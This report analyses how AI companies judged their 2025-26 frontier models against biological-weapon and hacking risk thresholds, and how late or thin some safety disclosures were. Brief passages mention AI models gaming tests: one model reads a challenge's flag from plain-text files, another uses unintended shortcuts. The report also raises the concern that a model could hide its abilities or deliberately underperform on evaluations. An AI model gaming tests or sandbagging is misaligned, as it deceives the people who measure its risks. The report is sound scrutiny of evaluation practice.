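Besides the uplift ratio, Anthropic had evidence from the knowledge questions and from the critical errors that remained in people's plans and in the experts' conversations with the model.

The 33 knowledge questions cover particular steps toward a biological weapon. Anthropic collected answers in the summer of 2024 from three groups: novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field, and specialists with doctorates. Outside experts graded the model's answers by hand and judged 17 of them better than the specialists' answers. Extended thinking often did not seem to help.

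Seventeen is well short of 27, but it is about what a model exactly as good as a specialist with a doctorate would score. Ignoring ties, such a model would win 16 or 17 of the 33 questions on average, and would win 27 or more only about once in 6,000 tries. Anthropic set the 27-question threshold for answers that match or exceed the experts' but reported only the answers that were better, so any ties would bring the model closer to 27.

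Anthropic treats the model in this test as a stand-in for a novice using it. If that is right, a novice with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer dangerous questions about as well as a specialist, which sounds like significant help. The best defense of the cutoff is that making a weapon takes many steps and one bad answer can ruin the effort, so advice that is better than a specialist's only half the time may not be enough. But an answer worse than a specialist's can still be useful, and Anthropic did not report how bad the model's losing answers were.

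The critical errors in participants' plans are better evidence of whether the plans would work than the rubric scores are. Anthropic reported that no participant, with or without the model, produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. Even the employee who scored 91 percent made mistakes that would have caused the plan to fail. Deloitte's specialists, who spent three days probing the model, judged that its abilities did not warrant ASL-3 because it still made errors that would have prevented success, although some experts noted clear improvements in its knowledge of certain stages.

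These findings make it unlikely that someone could have followed the model's instructions from start to finish and succeeded. They are weaker evidence that the model was below the threshold, which concerns whether it gives significant help. The attacker in Anthropic's policy has up to a year to work, while the participants had 12 hours. A person with months could compare answers, notice an error and ask again. But an attacker would have no Deloitte grader to point out which step would make the plan fail, and might never find out. The two sets of errors are also not fully independent, because Deloitte both graded the plans and probed the model.

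Unlike OpenAI in January, Anthropic did not base its case mainly on the difficulty of laboratory work. It mentioned tacit knowledge as something that biology tests miss, but admitted that it was unsure how much hands-on skill mattered compared with knowledge, and that some experts thought the barrier overstated. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial that the company ran in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, and Claude made no visible difference. A trial with eight people and easy procedures proves little, but the result resembles the one from Los Alamos and would have made it awkward for Anthropic to argue that novices cannot manage in a laboratory.

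Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), in the planning trial and on the virology and knowledge questions. Since the predecessor was already in public use, releasing the new model probably added little danger. This also supports the decision to release it, though Anthropic did not make it part of its formal argument. But the similar results don't show that either model was well below the threshold, since both could have been near it.

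Together, the published results make it more likely than not that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold, but they do not show that it was far below. Anthropic had implied this when it warned about its next model, and it responded to that warning by speeding up work on classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous conversations. After the release, it decided to put stronger protections on its next and most advanced model whether or not tests showed that they were needed. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and to start learning from its mistakes with them. It tested the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by paying outside hackers to look for ways past them. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed those protections.

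### The hacking tests

Since Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, no hacking score could trigger ASL-3 automatically. Its main concern, it wrote, was whether a model could help unskilled non-state attackers greatly increase the scale of cyberattacks or the frequency of destructive ones. Anthropic was not sure that even this would be a catastrophic risk.

Anthropic and its partners built challenges meant to be harder and more realistic than public ones. Easy challenges take a person less than three hours, and medium ones take three to five. The model had up to 30 attempts at each challenge and five at each of three simulated networks.

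| Kind of task | Easy tasks solved | Medium tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 |
| Cryptography | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Exploiting running programs | 5 of 11 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Network challenges | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Simulated networks, with an attack tool | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 13 of 23 | 4 of 13 |

The previous model had solved 11 easy tasks and 2 medium ones. Anthropic had planned to run harder tasks only if the new model solved medium ones in several categories, including networks and running programs, or if security experts judged that it would significantly help unskilled attackers. Anthropic decided that the model had not done well enough and skipped the harder tasks. On Cybench, the public set of challenges that the American institute had used for o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of the 34 tasks it tried and its predecessor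 solved 14. Anthropic gave that test no weight in its reasoning.

Most of these results suggest that the model's skills were useful but uneven. It did well at attacking websites and badly on anything that required taking compiled programs apart. In one challenge, it could not get its attack to work, so it searched the computer's files and found the flag in plain text. This was clever, but it did not show the skill that the challenge was meant to test.

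The last two categories in the table are harder to reconcile. Anthropic described network challenges and simulated networks as its "key indicators for catastrophic risk". The model could not chain the steps together and solved none of the four network challenges. In two of the three simulated networks, which had between 25 and 50 machines each, it took over one machine after another and copied out all the target data, but it failed in the third.

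The difference was Incalmo, a tool built by outside collaborators, which the model used only in the simulated networks. It handles low-level technical actions and decisions so the model can concentrate on what to do next. Anthropic gave the two successes little weight because the tool did not yet work outside these scenarios, so an attacker could not use it as it was to break into a real company. Anthropic described the result as a "foreshadowing" of what such models might soon do in attack and defense.

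That is a fair reason to think the result posed no immediate danger, but a weaker reason to think the model lacked the ability. The successes suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already plan its way through a network of up to 48 machines and was held back by the technical details. OpenAI found something similar in April, when o3 got through the simulated retailer's network only after the company supplied part of the code. The limitation Anthropic pointed to is also in the tool, and somebody could build a more general one without changing the model. That reason would then no longer apply, and there would be no new release to prompt more tests.

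### How outside readers reacted

People who follow AI safety closely received the card warmly, and most paid more attention to its warning than to its conclusion that the model was below the weapons threshold. In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for trying harder than other companies, especially for testing six versions. He accepted the conclusion but thought the model was "getting close". He noted that the uplift of 2.1 times was not very far below the line and that the long-form virology score was in the uncertain zone. He also worried that the trial participants had less software support around the model than people would soon have. This seems a reasonable worry, because the participants could use any tools they liked but Anthropic didn't help them choose or use them.

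Mowshowitz was less careful about hacking, where he saw nothing close to ASL-3, although Anthropic had set no such line.

His post also collected other people's reactions. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, pointed out that the next model might need ASL-3. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought OpenAI had said much the same thing in the o3-mini card, but less openly. Luca Righetti, who had complained about missing evidence in his critique of o1-preview, praised both companies for publishing their results and noted that both expected to reach a threshold soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, approved of testing during training for a different reason. He argued that a company that tests only at the end might face a model already capable enough to hide what it can do.

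A few months later, Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) made a more pointed criticism, about elicitation. It examined Anthropic's tests for another risk, the automation of AI research. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet below that threshold too, partly because the model solved 23 percent of a set of hard programming tasks, short of the 50 percent cutoff. On a separate set of research engineering tasks designed by METR, Anthropic reported 24 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21 percent for its predecessor, but METR had earlier measured 51 percent for the predecessor. Anthropic warned that differences in its computer setup made the scores hard to compare, but did not mention METR's score. The gap between the predecessor's two scores was about ten times as large as the improvement from one model to the next, and most of it may have come from weaker elicitation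 by Anthropic.

Stein-Perlman also complained that Anthropic hardly discussed how its scores related to danger. For biology that is too harsh, since the company published a threshold for nearly every test and tied the uplift ratio to a threat analysis, though it did not publish the analysis. The elicitation problem doesn't necessarily apply to the biological tests either. In those, Anthropic generally used helpful-only versions where it had them, gave the model tools, refined its prompts after studying failures and took the best of several answers. However, nobody outside the company had their own scores to compare with its results on the planning trial and the knowledge questions, the tests on which the weapons verdict depended.

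## How did Google judge Gemini 2.5 Pro after it set off a cyber alert?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in late March 2025, at first without a model card, as Fortune (2025) reported. When the company later published its safety results, it judged that the model had reached none of Google's critical capability levels. Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models states the same conclusion.

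Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to cross the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, which concerns help with high-impact cyberattacks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on May 9, the March version crossed it, and the public had been using that version for weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an outside summary, also lists the alert as crossed and both of Google's cyber levels as unreached.

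Google thought revisions "in the next few months" could produce a model at the critical level. It said it would test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. It kept the model on the market and released an updated version in May. Google repeated some of the cyber tests on the new version and judged that it was also below the critical level.

### How the two lines work

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds "significantly below" the critical levels but gives no figure for the distance. The gap has to be wide enough to cover the progress that models might make between two rounds of testing. The reasoning goes like this:

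1. Google tests its best models at regular intervals, and also tests any model that looks like an exceptional jump.
2. If a model is below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round will improve by more than the gap.
3. It can therefore treat those later models as below the critical level without testing them in full.
4. If a model crosses the alert threshold, the assumption no longer covers that risk. Google then has to judge directly whether the model, and each one after it, has reached the critical level.

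On a hypothetical scale with the alert at 60 and the critical level at 100, a model's score of 59 would give assurance that its successors will stay below the critical level, as long as none of them gains more than 40 points before the next tests, but a score of 61 would not give that assurance.

Google can provisionally judge a Gemini model before testing it, based on results from earlier models. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It did not repeat the biological tests on the May version of 2.5 Pro because the March version had stayed below the biological alert threshold, but it did have to repeat cyber tests.

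When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google must draw up a response plan but does not have to withhold the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) says that a model below the critical level is acceptable to release because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Under the same version, the response plan may include updating the alert threshold if the model turns out to be still far from the critical level.

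That last option can be reasonable, because an alert that goes off much too early is of little use. Google also allows itself to adjust the thresholds if progress is so fast that the gap has become too small. But as long as Google keeps the size of the gap secret, outsiders cannot tell whether an adjustment is justified or merely convenient. For the same reason, they cannot check Google DeepMind's claim, in the framework that applied to 2.5 Pro, that it had chosen its critical levels to be conservative.

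### The hacking tests

Google used two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. In both, it rated a challenge easy if a college student could solve it, medium if a graduate student could and hard if it required an experienced security professional.

The older set combined a public collection of easy challenges, 13 medium ones that Google wrote, and 13 hard ones from Hack The Box, a hacking practice site. Google used this set only for its other cyber level, which concerned automating whole attacks on weakly defended organizations. A model that fails these challenges cannot run an attack by itself, but Google pointed out that it might still save a human attacker a lot of work on parts of an attack that the challenges do not cover.

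For that second danger, Google built what it later called the key-skills benchmark. It studied real attacks and picked out four skills they depend on: researching a target, writing attack software, using existing tools and staying hidden. An outside vendor supplied challenges that test these skills. Google reasoned that even partly automating them could make a sophisticated attack cheaper.

| Model, 2025 | Older set: easy, medium, hard | Key skills: easy, medium, hard |
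|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | 75 of 76, 10 of 13, 1 of 13 | 6 of 8, 11 of 28, 4 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May | Not reported | 5 of 8, 13 of 28, 4 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | 73 of 76, 13 of 13, 3 of 13 | 6 of 8, 17 of 28, 4 of 12 |

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that pursues several lines of reasoning at once. Its key-skills scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because Google had since made a few of the challenges more realistic and therefore harder.

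Google argued that 2.5 Pro was below the critical level because it failed most of the hard challenges, which the company considered representative of real-world scenarios. The scoring was generous, since one success in many attempts counted as a solution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports 50 attempts per challenge for the May version of 2.5 Pro. A model that fails a challenge 50 times in a row probably can't solve it, at least with the tools it has.

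The critical level was also hard to reach, because it required a tenfold cut in the cost of a high-impact attack. A model that did half the work of an attack for free would only halve the cost, well short of the 90 percent cut required. A model that solves a third of the professional-level challenges is plausibly well below that level.

Google never published a method for converting the number of challenges Gemini 2.5 Pro solved into the money it would save an attacker. It didn't publish the score that set off the alert or the score that would amount to a tenfold saving. Its cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and the model's individual attempts, then judged whether the model had reached the risk threshold.

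### "Consistently or completely"

The biological evidence for 2.5 Pro was weaker than the cyber evidence. Google ran six multiple-choice tests: an early version of SecureBio's virology test, three parts of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry parts of a public test of hazardous knowledge. The model scored significantly higher than every earlier Gemini on all six. High scores cannot rule out danger, and Google named no pass mark, so the tests contributed nothing to its verdict.

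Specialists also assessed the model's written answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Google left chemical topics to outside testers. The questions ranged from ones a layperson might ask to ones only a specialist with a doctorate and years of experience could answer. The specialists found the answers more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, and some of them potentially usable. Google conceded that the model might lower barriers at several stages of some routes to a weapon. Google placed the model below the critical level because the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Google uses "bottleneck" to mean a difficult step that an attack requires.

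Google could truthfully say that the model did not "consistently or completely" get someone through the bottlenecks even if it got them through every bottleneck some of the time, or through most of them every time. The critical level in Google's framework did not require help to be consistent or complete. A model reached it if it could "significantly assist" an actor with few resources and so substantially raise the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Help with three difficult steps out of four might well do that, if the person could manage the fourth or hire someone who could.

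The word "consistently" is more reassuring if users can't recognize a bad answer. Suppose an attack has four bottlenecks and a model gives usable advice on each 60 percent of the time. Someone who asks once at each bottleneck and believes the reply has a 13 percent chance of getting good advice at all four. The chance rises to 77 percent for someone who asks three times at each and can pick out a good reply. A novice is probably closer to the first person. Google's outside testers later found that Deep Think sometimes made errors that only an expert would notice, which gives some support to Google's reading.

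In its hacking tests, Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 50 attempts, the opposite of its rule for biology. One reason for the difference is that a hacker learns at once whether an attack has worked, while someone growing a culture may not. Still, if the model had solved a biology bottleneck as rarely as it solved some of these challenges, Google would have counted that as a failure.

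Google also observed that Gemini 2.0 could already provide much of what 2.5 Pro did. That comparison is irrelevant, because the baseline in Google's own definition is using no generative AI, not using an earlier model. Google also compared 2.5 Pro with what people can find by searching the web, which is closer to that baseline, and found "incremental uplift".

### Deep Think crosses the biological alert

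On August 1, 2025, Google released Deep Think and reported that the model had crossed the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google could not decide whether the model had also reached the critical level.

In the open-ended questions, Google again found that the model did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through all the key steps. Google had described the spring result in nearly the same words and considered it enough for a "no", but its August verdict was "more evaluation needed".

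Google DeepMind added expert red-teaming to its usual tests, and this provided the main new evidence. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific scenarios covering everything an attacker with few resources would need. They estimated how much the model would increase the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google said it declared the alert mainly because of this exercise and the model's general capabilities.

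The card for 2.5 Pro reported no such exercise. Deep Think was a stronger model, which surely explains some of the difference between the two verdicts. But some of it may have come from the better test, and 2.5 Pro might have reached the biological alert threshold too if the same 15 people had tested it.

This result was also awkward for the two-line design, because the gap between the lines was supposed to be wide enough to allow for that much progress. In May, Google had written that its tests of Gemini 2.5 made it unlikely that any model developed before the next regular round would reach a critical level in biology. Less than three months later, it could not rule that out for Deep Think. In Google's defense, it had also promised to test any exceptional jump, and it did so before release. It eventually concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, so its prediction held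 up. It announced this three months after the model's release, with the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google added safeguards before it had the answer. It launched Deep Think with measures to block dangerous replies, automated monitoring that passed suspicious conversations to human reviewers, and the ability to disable accounts. An internal council reviewed a safety case before the launch, although Google's framework strictly required one only for a model at the critical level. Google gave much less detail about its measures against hacking. It wrote that it had "deployed mitigations" and was testing more often.

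### Gemini 3 Pro and a new set of challenges

Google rewrote its framework in September 2025, after Deep Think and before its next major model. Google DeepMind (2025) said the rewrite drew on lessons from using the earlier versions. The new framework used expected harm as the standard for both critical levels and dropped the tenfold saving, which had been the only number in the cyber definition.

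The verdicts that followed were these:

| Model | CBRN | Cyber uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Below the alert | Alert crossed, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert crossed, critical level undecided, later judged not reached | Alert crossed, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Below the alert, under the new definition | Alert crossed, critical level not reached |
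| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Below the alert | Alert crossed, critical level not reached |

In biology, a newer model fell below a threshold that an older one had crossed. Google DeepMind attributed this to the framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The newer model was no less knowledgeable, as it did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about as well on the virology test.

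The new definition is stricter in one respect, because it covers attackers with medium resources as well as those with few. Google also had more evidence this time. Its red-teamers found that the model's main advantage over the internet alone was saving time. Outside testers thought it might save time for technically trained people but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to those with less training. This is decent evidence that the danger was limited, but it would have been more convincing if Google had also reported Gemini 3 Pro's results under the old definition or Deep Think's under the new one.

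Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges in the hacking tests. It found an unintended shortcut on two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and counted them. Google reported a score of 6 for the 2.5 models, up from 4 in its earlier model cards, perhaps because of a later version, more attempts or better tools.

So the reason Google had given for its verdicts in the spring and summer no longer applied. Google had expected this and had commissioned 13 harder challenges from the same vendor. Each requires the model to carry out a full attack, for example by exploring a network, breaking into one machine and then finding a way into the next. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google took these preliminary results as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

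The new set is more realistic, and Google deserves credit for having it ready. Google now described the old hard challenges, which it had once called representative of real-world scenarios, as tests of "individual bottleneck tasks". But the new set is better suited to testing for the old automation level than for the uplift level, which was the one in question. Google itself had explained in May that a model that can't hack on its own may still greatly help a human. A model that completes six stages of an attack and fails the seventh scores zero, the same as one that fails the first, even though it would be much more useful to an attacker who can handle the seventh stage. The number of stages completed would have been more informative than the number of challenges solved.

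Google does have a method for estimating the cost of cyberattacks. For Gemini 3 Pro, it examined more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked specialists what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably take over. A threshold based on those estimates could be quite precise. In its published verdict, though, Google cites only the 11 challenges and the score of zero.

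Google published no challenge scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports "an increase in cyber capabilities" over Gemini 3 Pro and the same verdict. Google added that the model's Deep Think mode did considerably worse after accounting for the cost of running it, which is a sensible adjustment when the concern is cheaper attacks. On biology, Google had described the information from Gemini 3 Pro as "occasionally actionable". It described the information from 3.1 Pro as "highly accurate and actionable", but still not novel or complete enough at critical stages.

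### Time between the lines

An early alert is a good idea because safeguards take months to build. Google's alert came when the model solved a third of the hard challenges, and within eight months a successor had solved nearly all of them. In the meantime, Google had added safeguards and prepared a harder test. For Deep Think, it had protections running while it was still assessing whether they were necessary.

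Before a model sets off the alert, Google can rely on a fairly simple argument about the rate of progress. Its approach is weaker afterwards, because the verdict then depends on where the critical level is, and Google has not published what result would count as reaching it. From March 2025 to February 2026, four successive models set off the alert for hacking, so the alert no longer showed which was more dangerous. On the key-skills benchmark, a model that solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges was above the alert threshold and one that solved 11 was below the critical level, so almost no score on that test could have changed the verdict.

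The verdicts may still have been right. A model that cannot complete a single realistic attack probably does not greatly change the economics of the most damaging ones. But during that year, an outsider could have predicted Google's next verdict better by assuming it would match the previous one than by looking at the scores.

Google changed the design of its framework again in April 2026, when it issued the fourth version in two years. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was the only version Google issued without a press release. It added "tracked capability levels", which are lower than the critical levels and have their own safeguards. This partly fixes the problem, because a model can now need safeguards before it reaches a critical level. Google set a tracked level for CBRN weapons but not for hacking, where its models had spent a year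 above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

Google released the next generation more cautiously, giving Gemini 4 Argon first to selected cyber defenders, as Kovacs (2026) reported on October 1, 2026, in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Later that month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN and discussed whether it had recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. On November 10, Google made a newer model generally available, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Starting with vetted defenders suggests that Google took Argon's hacking ability seriously, but neither release by itself shows whether Google judged the model to be above or below the critical level.

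## Which frontier models of 2025 came out without a published verdict?

In 2025, five companies released leading models without a published verdict, or without the test results behind one. OpenAI and Google each published a verdict weeks after release, and OpenAI declared another model, GPT-4.1, exempt. xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 3 without a safety report and published Grok 4's report six weeks after the model's release. Meta mentioned tests of Llama 4 but did not publish the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek had no published framework for judging its models.

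| Model | Released in 2025 | Safety document | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | Early February | Card on February 25 | Medium | Medium |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25 | Card on April 16, framework results on April 28 | Critical level not reached | Alert crossed, critical level not reached |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14 | None | No verdict | No verdict |
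| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June | Apparently none of its own | Only the verdict on o3 | Only the verdict on o3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 17 | None | No verdict | No verdict |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9 | Card on August 20 | Scores above experts, but no threshold for ability | "Below the level of a human professional", but no threshold for ability |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April | Card at release | Tests mentioned, no results | Tests mentioned, no results |
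| R1 (DeepSeek) | January | No safety framework | No verdict | No verdict |

### Verdicts that came late

OpenAI published the system card for deep research 22 days after launch, by TIME's count. At first, only subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan could use the product. OpenAI wrote that it had finished its framework tests and internal reviews before launch, and that it did more probing and automated testing between launch and the wider release. Readers therefore can't be sure that every result in the card existed at launch.

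Google took longer and gave its model to far more people. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and within days opened it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The first model card followed on April 16. In it, Google DeepMind listed tests under its safety framework among the work done before release, but gave no results or verdict. Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", and added the detailed evaluations to the card on April 28, 34 days after the model's release.

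Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first card "meager". He thought that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Google said it had tested 2.5 Pro before release. Its statement for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google's card lists those two kinds of test separately from the framework tests, which are the ones that matter for a verdict. Google can also judge a model provisionally from its predecessor's results. The April card implies that Google had run framework tests on 2.5 Pro itself by March 25, but gives no dates for them.

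The company's main defense was that the March release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product team, said on April 3 that Google uses such releases to collect limited feedback, and that it would publish a card when the model went into full production. This is partly reasonable, because Google replaced the March version in May, and a report on a version that is about to change soon goes out of date. But a risk threshold concerns what people could do with the model, which depends on who can use it, and calling the release experimental did not stop attackers from using it with a free account.

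### Models declared exempt

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, two days before o3. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would get no system card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI said its reasoning models did better on many tests. In May, it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and gave free users a smaller version. It argued then that the model "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, 2025).

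The argument is, in effect, that if OpenAI's strongest model is below a threshold, its weaker models must be too. GPT-4.1 was certainly weaker than o3 in general. In a comparison Google DeepMind published in May, it scored 66.3 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 83.3 percent for o3. It was probably below the High threshold too.

Still, the argument leaves little room for error when the stronger model is "on the cusp", as OpenAI said of o3 in biology. General ability is also an imperfect guide to dangerous ability. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-4o had scored about the same as o1-preview, a much better reasoner. Nor could OpenAI rely on its verdict for GPT-4o, because it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable. Kahn and Nolan concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded thresholds that GPT-4o had not.

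OpenAI had not followed this rule two months earlier, when it published a full system card for GPT-4.5. That model also trailed a reasoning model OpenAI had already released, scoring 71.4 percent on the same science questions to o3-mini's 79.7. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI had also issued reports for earlier fine-tuned models. It described tests by the security company SplxAI, which found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to get around safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. Those tests measured the model's safeguards rather than its abilities, so they cannot replace a verdict.

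The case is less clear for o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June. OpenAI seems to have treated the o3 card as covering it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists o3-pro as the predecessor of a setting that runs a model with extra computation in parallel. If o3-pro was o3 with more computation, it had no new knowledge, and a separate card may look unnecessary.

However, extra computation can change the results. With repeated attempts, o1 had matched human experts on Cloning Scenarios, and Google gave Deep Think, its own parallel version of Gemini 2.5, a separate model card and a different biological verdict. An upgrade of this kind justifies new tests, especially for a model that was already close to a risk threshold.

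### xAI's two releases

xAI published no safety report for Grok 3, which Musk called "an order of magnitude more capable" than Grok 2. According to The American Bazaar, xAI trained it with ten times as much computing time as Grok 2. Under Anthropic's policy, a fourfold rise in effective compute would have required a full assessment.

In the same month, xAI did publish a draft safety framework, but it applied only to future models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). It therefore did not cover Grok 3 or any other model the company was already building. xAI promised an updated version within three months and missed the deadline, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*.

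xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, again without a report. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, told critics that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI did not answer questions about whether a card existed.

Researchers at other AI companies publicly protested the release, which is fairly unusual. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI also objected, Futurism reported, and pointed out that other developers customarily publish system cards. Although both men worked for competitors, their complaint was easy to verify.

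xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on August 20, 42 days after the model. It reports that Grok 4's biological abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". On BioLP-Bench, the model scored 44 to 47 percent, against 38.4 percent for experts. On SecureBio's virology test, it scored 60 percent through xAI's developer service and 71 percent in the consumer app, against 22.1 percent for virologists. That comparison flatters the model somewhat, because xAI used only the questions without images, which make up less than a third of the test.

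xAI nevertheless judged that Grok 4 presented a "low risk" of malicious use. For biology, the judgment rested on safeguards. The xAI (2025) framework of the same date sets no level of biological ability that would trigger stronger protection. Instead, it sets a limit on answers: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

This is a reasonable way to design a framework. A company that accepts that its model is dangerous without safeguards no longer has to prove that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, but it does have to show that the safeguards work. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, noticed that xAI never said whether Grok 4 met the limit. The card gives answer rates of zero or 1 percent, but for a broader set of questions about serious crimes. Stein-Perlman also found that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards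 when it came out in July, and that it still answered a direct request about making a chemical weapon a week or so after xAI published the card, though it stopped soon afterwards.

As with OpenAI's monitor for o3, a low chance of getting an answer on each attempt offers less protection against a user who keeps trying. If the chance is 1 in 20, a user who makes 14 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting an answer.

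For hacking, xAI did rely on Grok 4's lack of ability, citing outside tests which showed that it was worse than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack. A model could fall short of that standard and still help an amateur a great deal. The card originally named the British government's AI Security Institute as the tester. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI deleted the name a day or two later without announcing it, but left the claim and the card's date unchanged.

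A week after publishing its framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that exceeded the framework's limit on dishonesty. The framework required a dishonesty rate below 50 percent, and the model's was 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the release was safe partly because the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4, although the framework contained no exception for weaker models. OpenAI had similarly compared GPT-4.1 with its reasoning models.

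xAI's documents have since become more conventional. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes tests for CBRN and cyber risks under a newer framework, with methods and results for each.

### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta published a model card with Llama 4 in April 2025 and said it had tested the models' ability to assist with biological threats and cyberattacks, but it did not publish the scores. Amazon described some expert probing of its Nova models but gave no findings.

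DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that drew worldwide attention, in January 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) does not list the company among the twelve developers with published frameworks. Without a framework, DeepSeek had no thresholds to judge R1 against, and so no verdict to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek a failing grade but added that voluntary disclosure is much less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI by law.

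Meta and DeepSeek let people download their models' weights. Outsiders can test these models more thoroughly than Gemini or Grok because they can remove the safety training themselves, but so can attackers. A verdict on these models matters most before release, because if a later test shows that one is dangerous, the developer cannot add a filter to the copies people already have or withdraw them.

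### The promises

Critics accused the companies mainly of breaking two sets of voluntary commitments. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Meta and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report with every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. According to the terms Nolan and Kahn quote, the reports were to cover the model's limitations, the results of adversarial testing, and the safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

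In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four joined later. They agreed to test models before deploying them and to "provide public transparency" about how they carried out the commitments. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but they agreed to share more detail with their home governments. They also promised to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in assessing risks.

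Neither text set a deadline for publication, so the charges hold up better against some companies than others:

- Google signed both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough to fall under the White House promise. Google did publish a report in the end. It called the accusation "inaccurate", which is defensible on the letter of the text. But a promise to report on a release means little if the report can come at any time afterwards.
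- OpenAI signed both and could make the same defense for deep research. GPT-4.1 was less capable than models OpenAI had already released, so the White House promise probably did not cover it.
- xAI signed only the Seoul commitments. It published nothing about Grok 3's risks, and that is the clearest breach of the year.
- Meta signed both. Its card for Llama 4 mentioned the tests, but the White House promise called for the evaluations themselves unless publishing them would be irresponsible.
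- DeepSeek signed neither.

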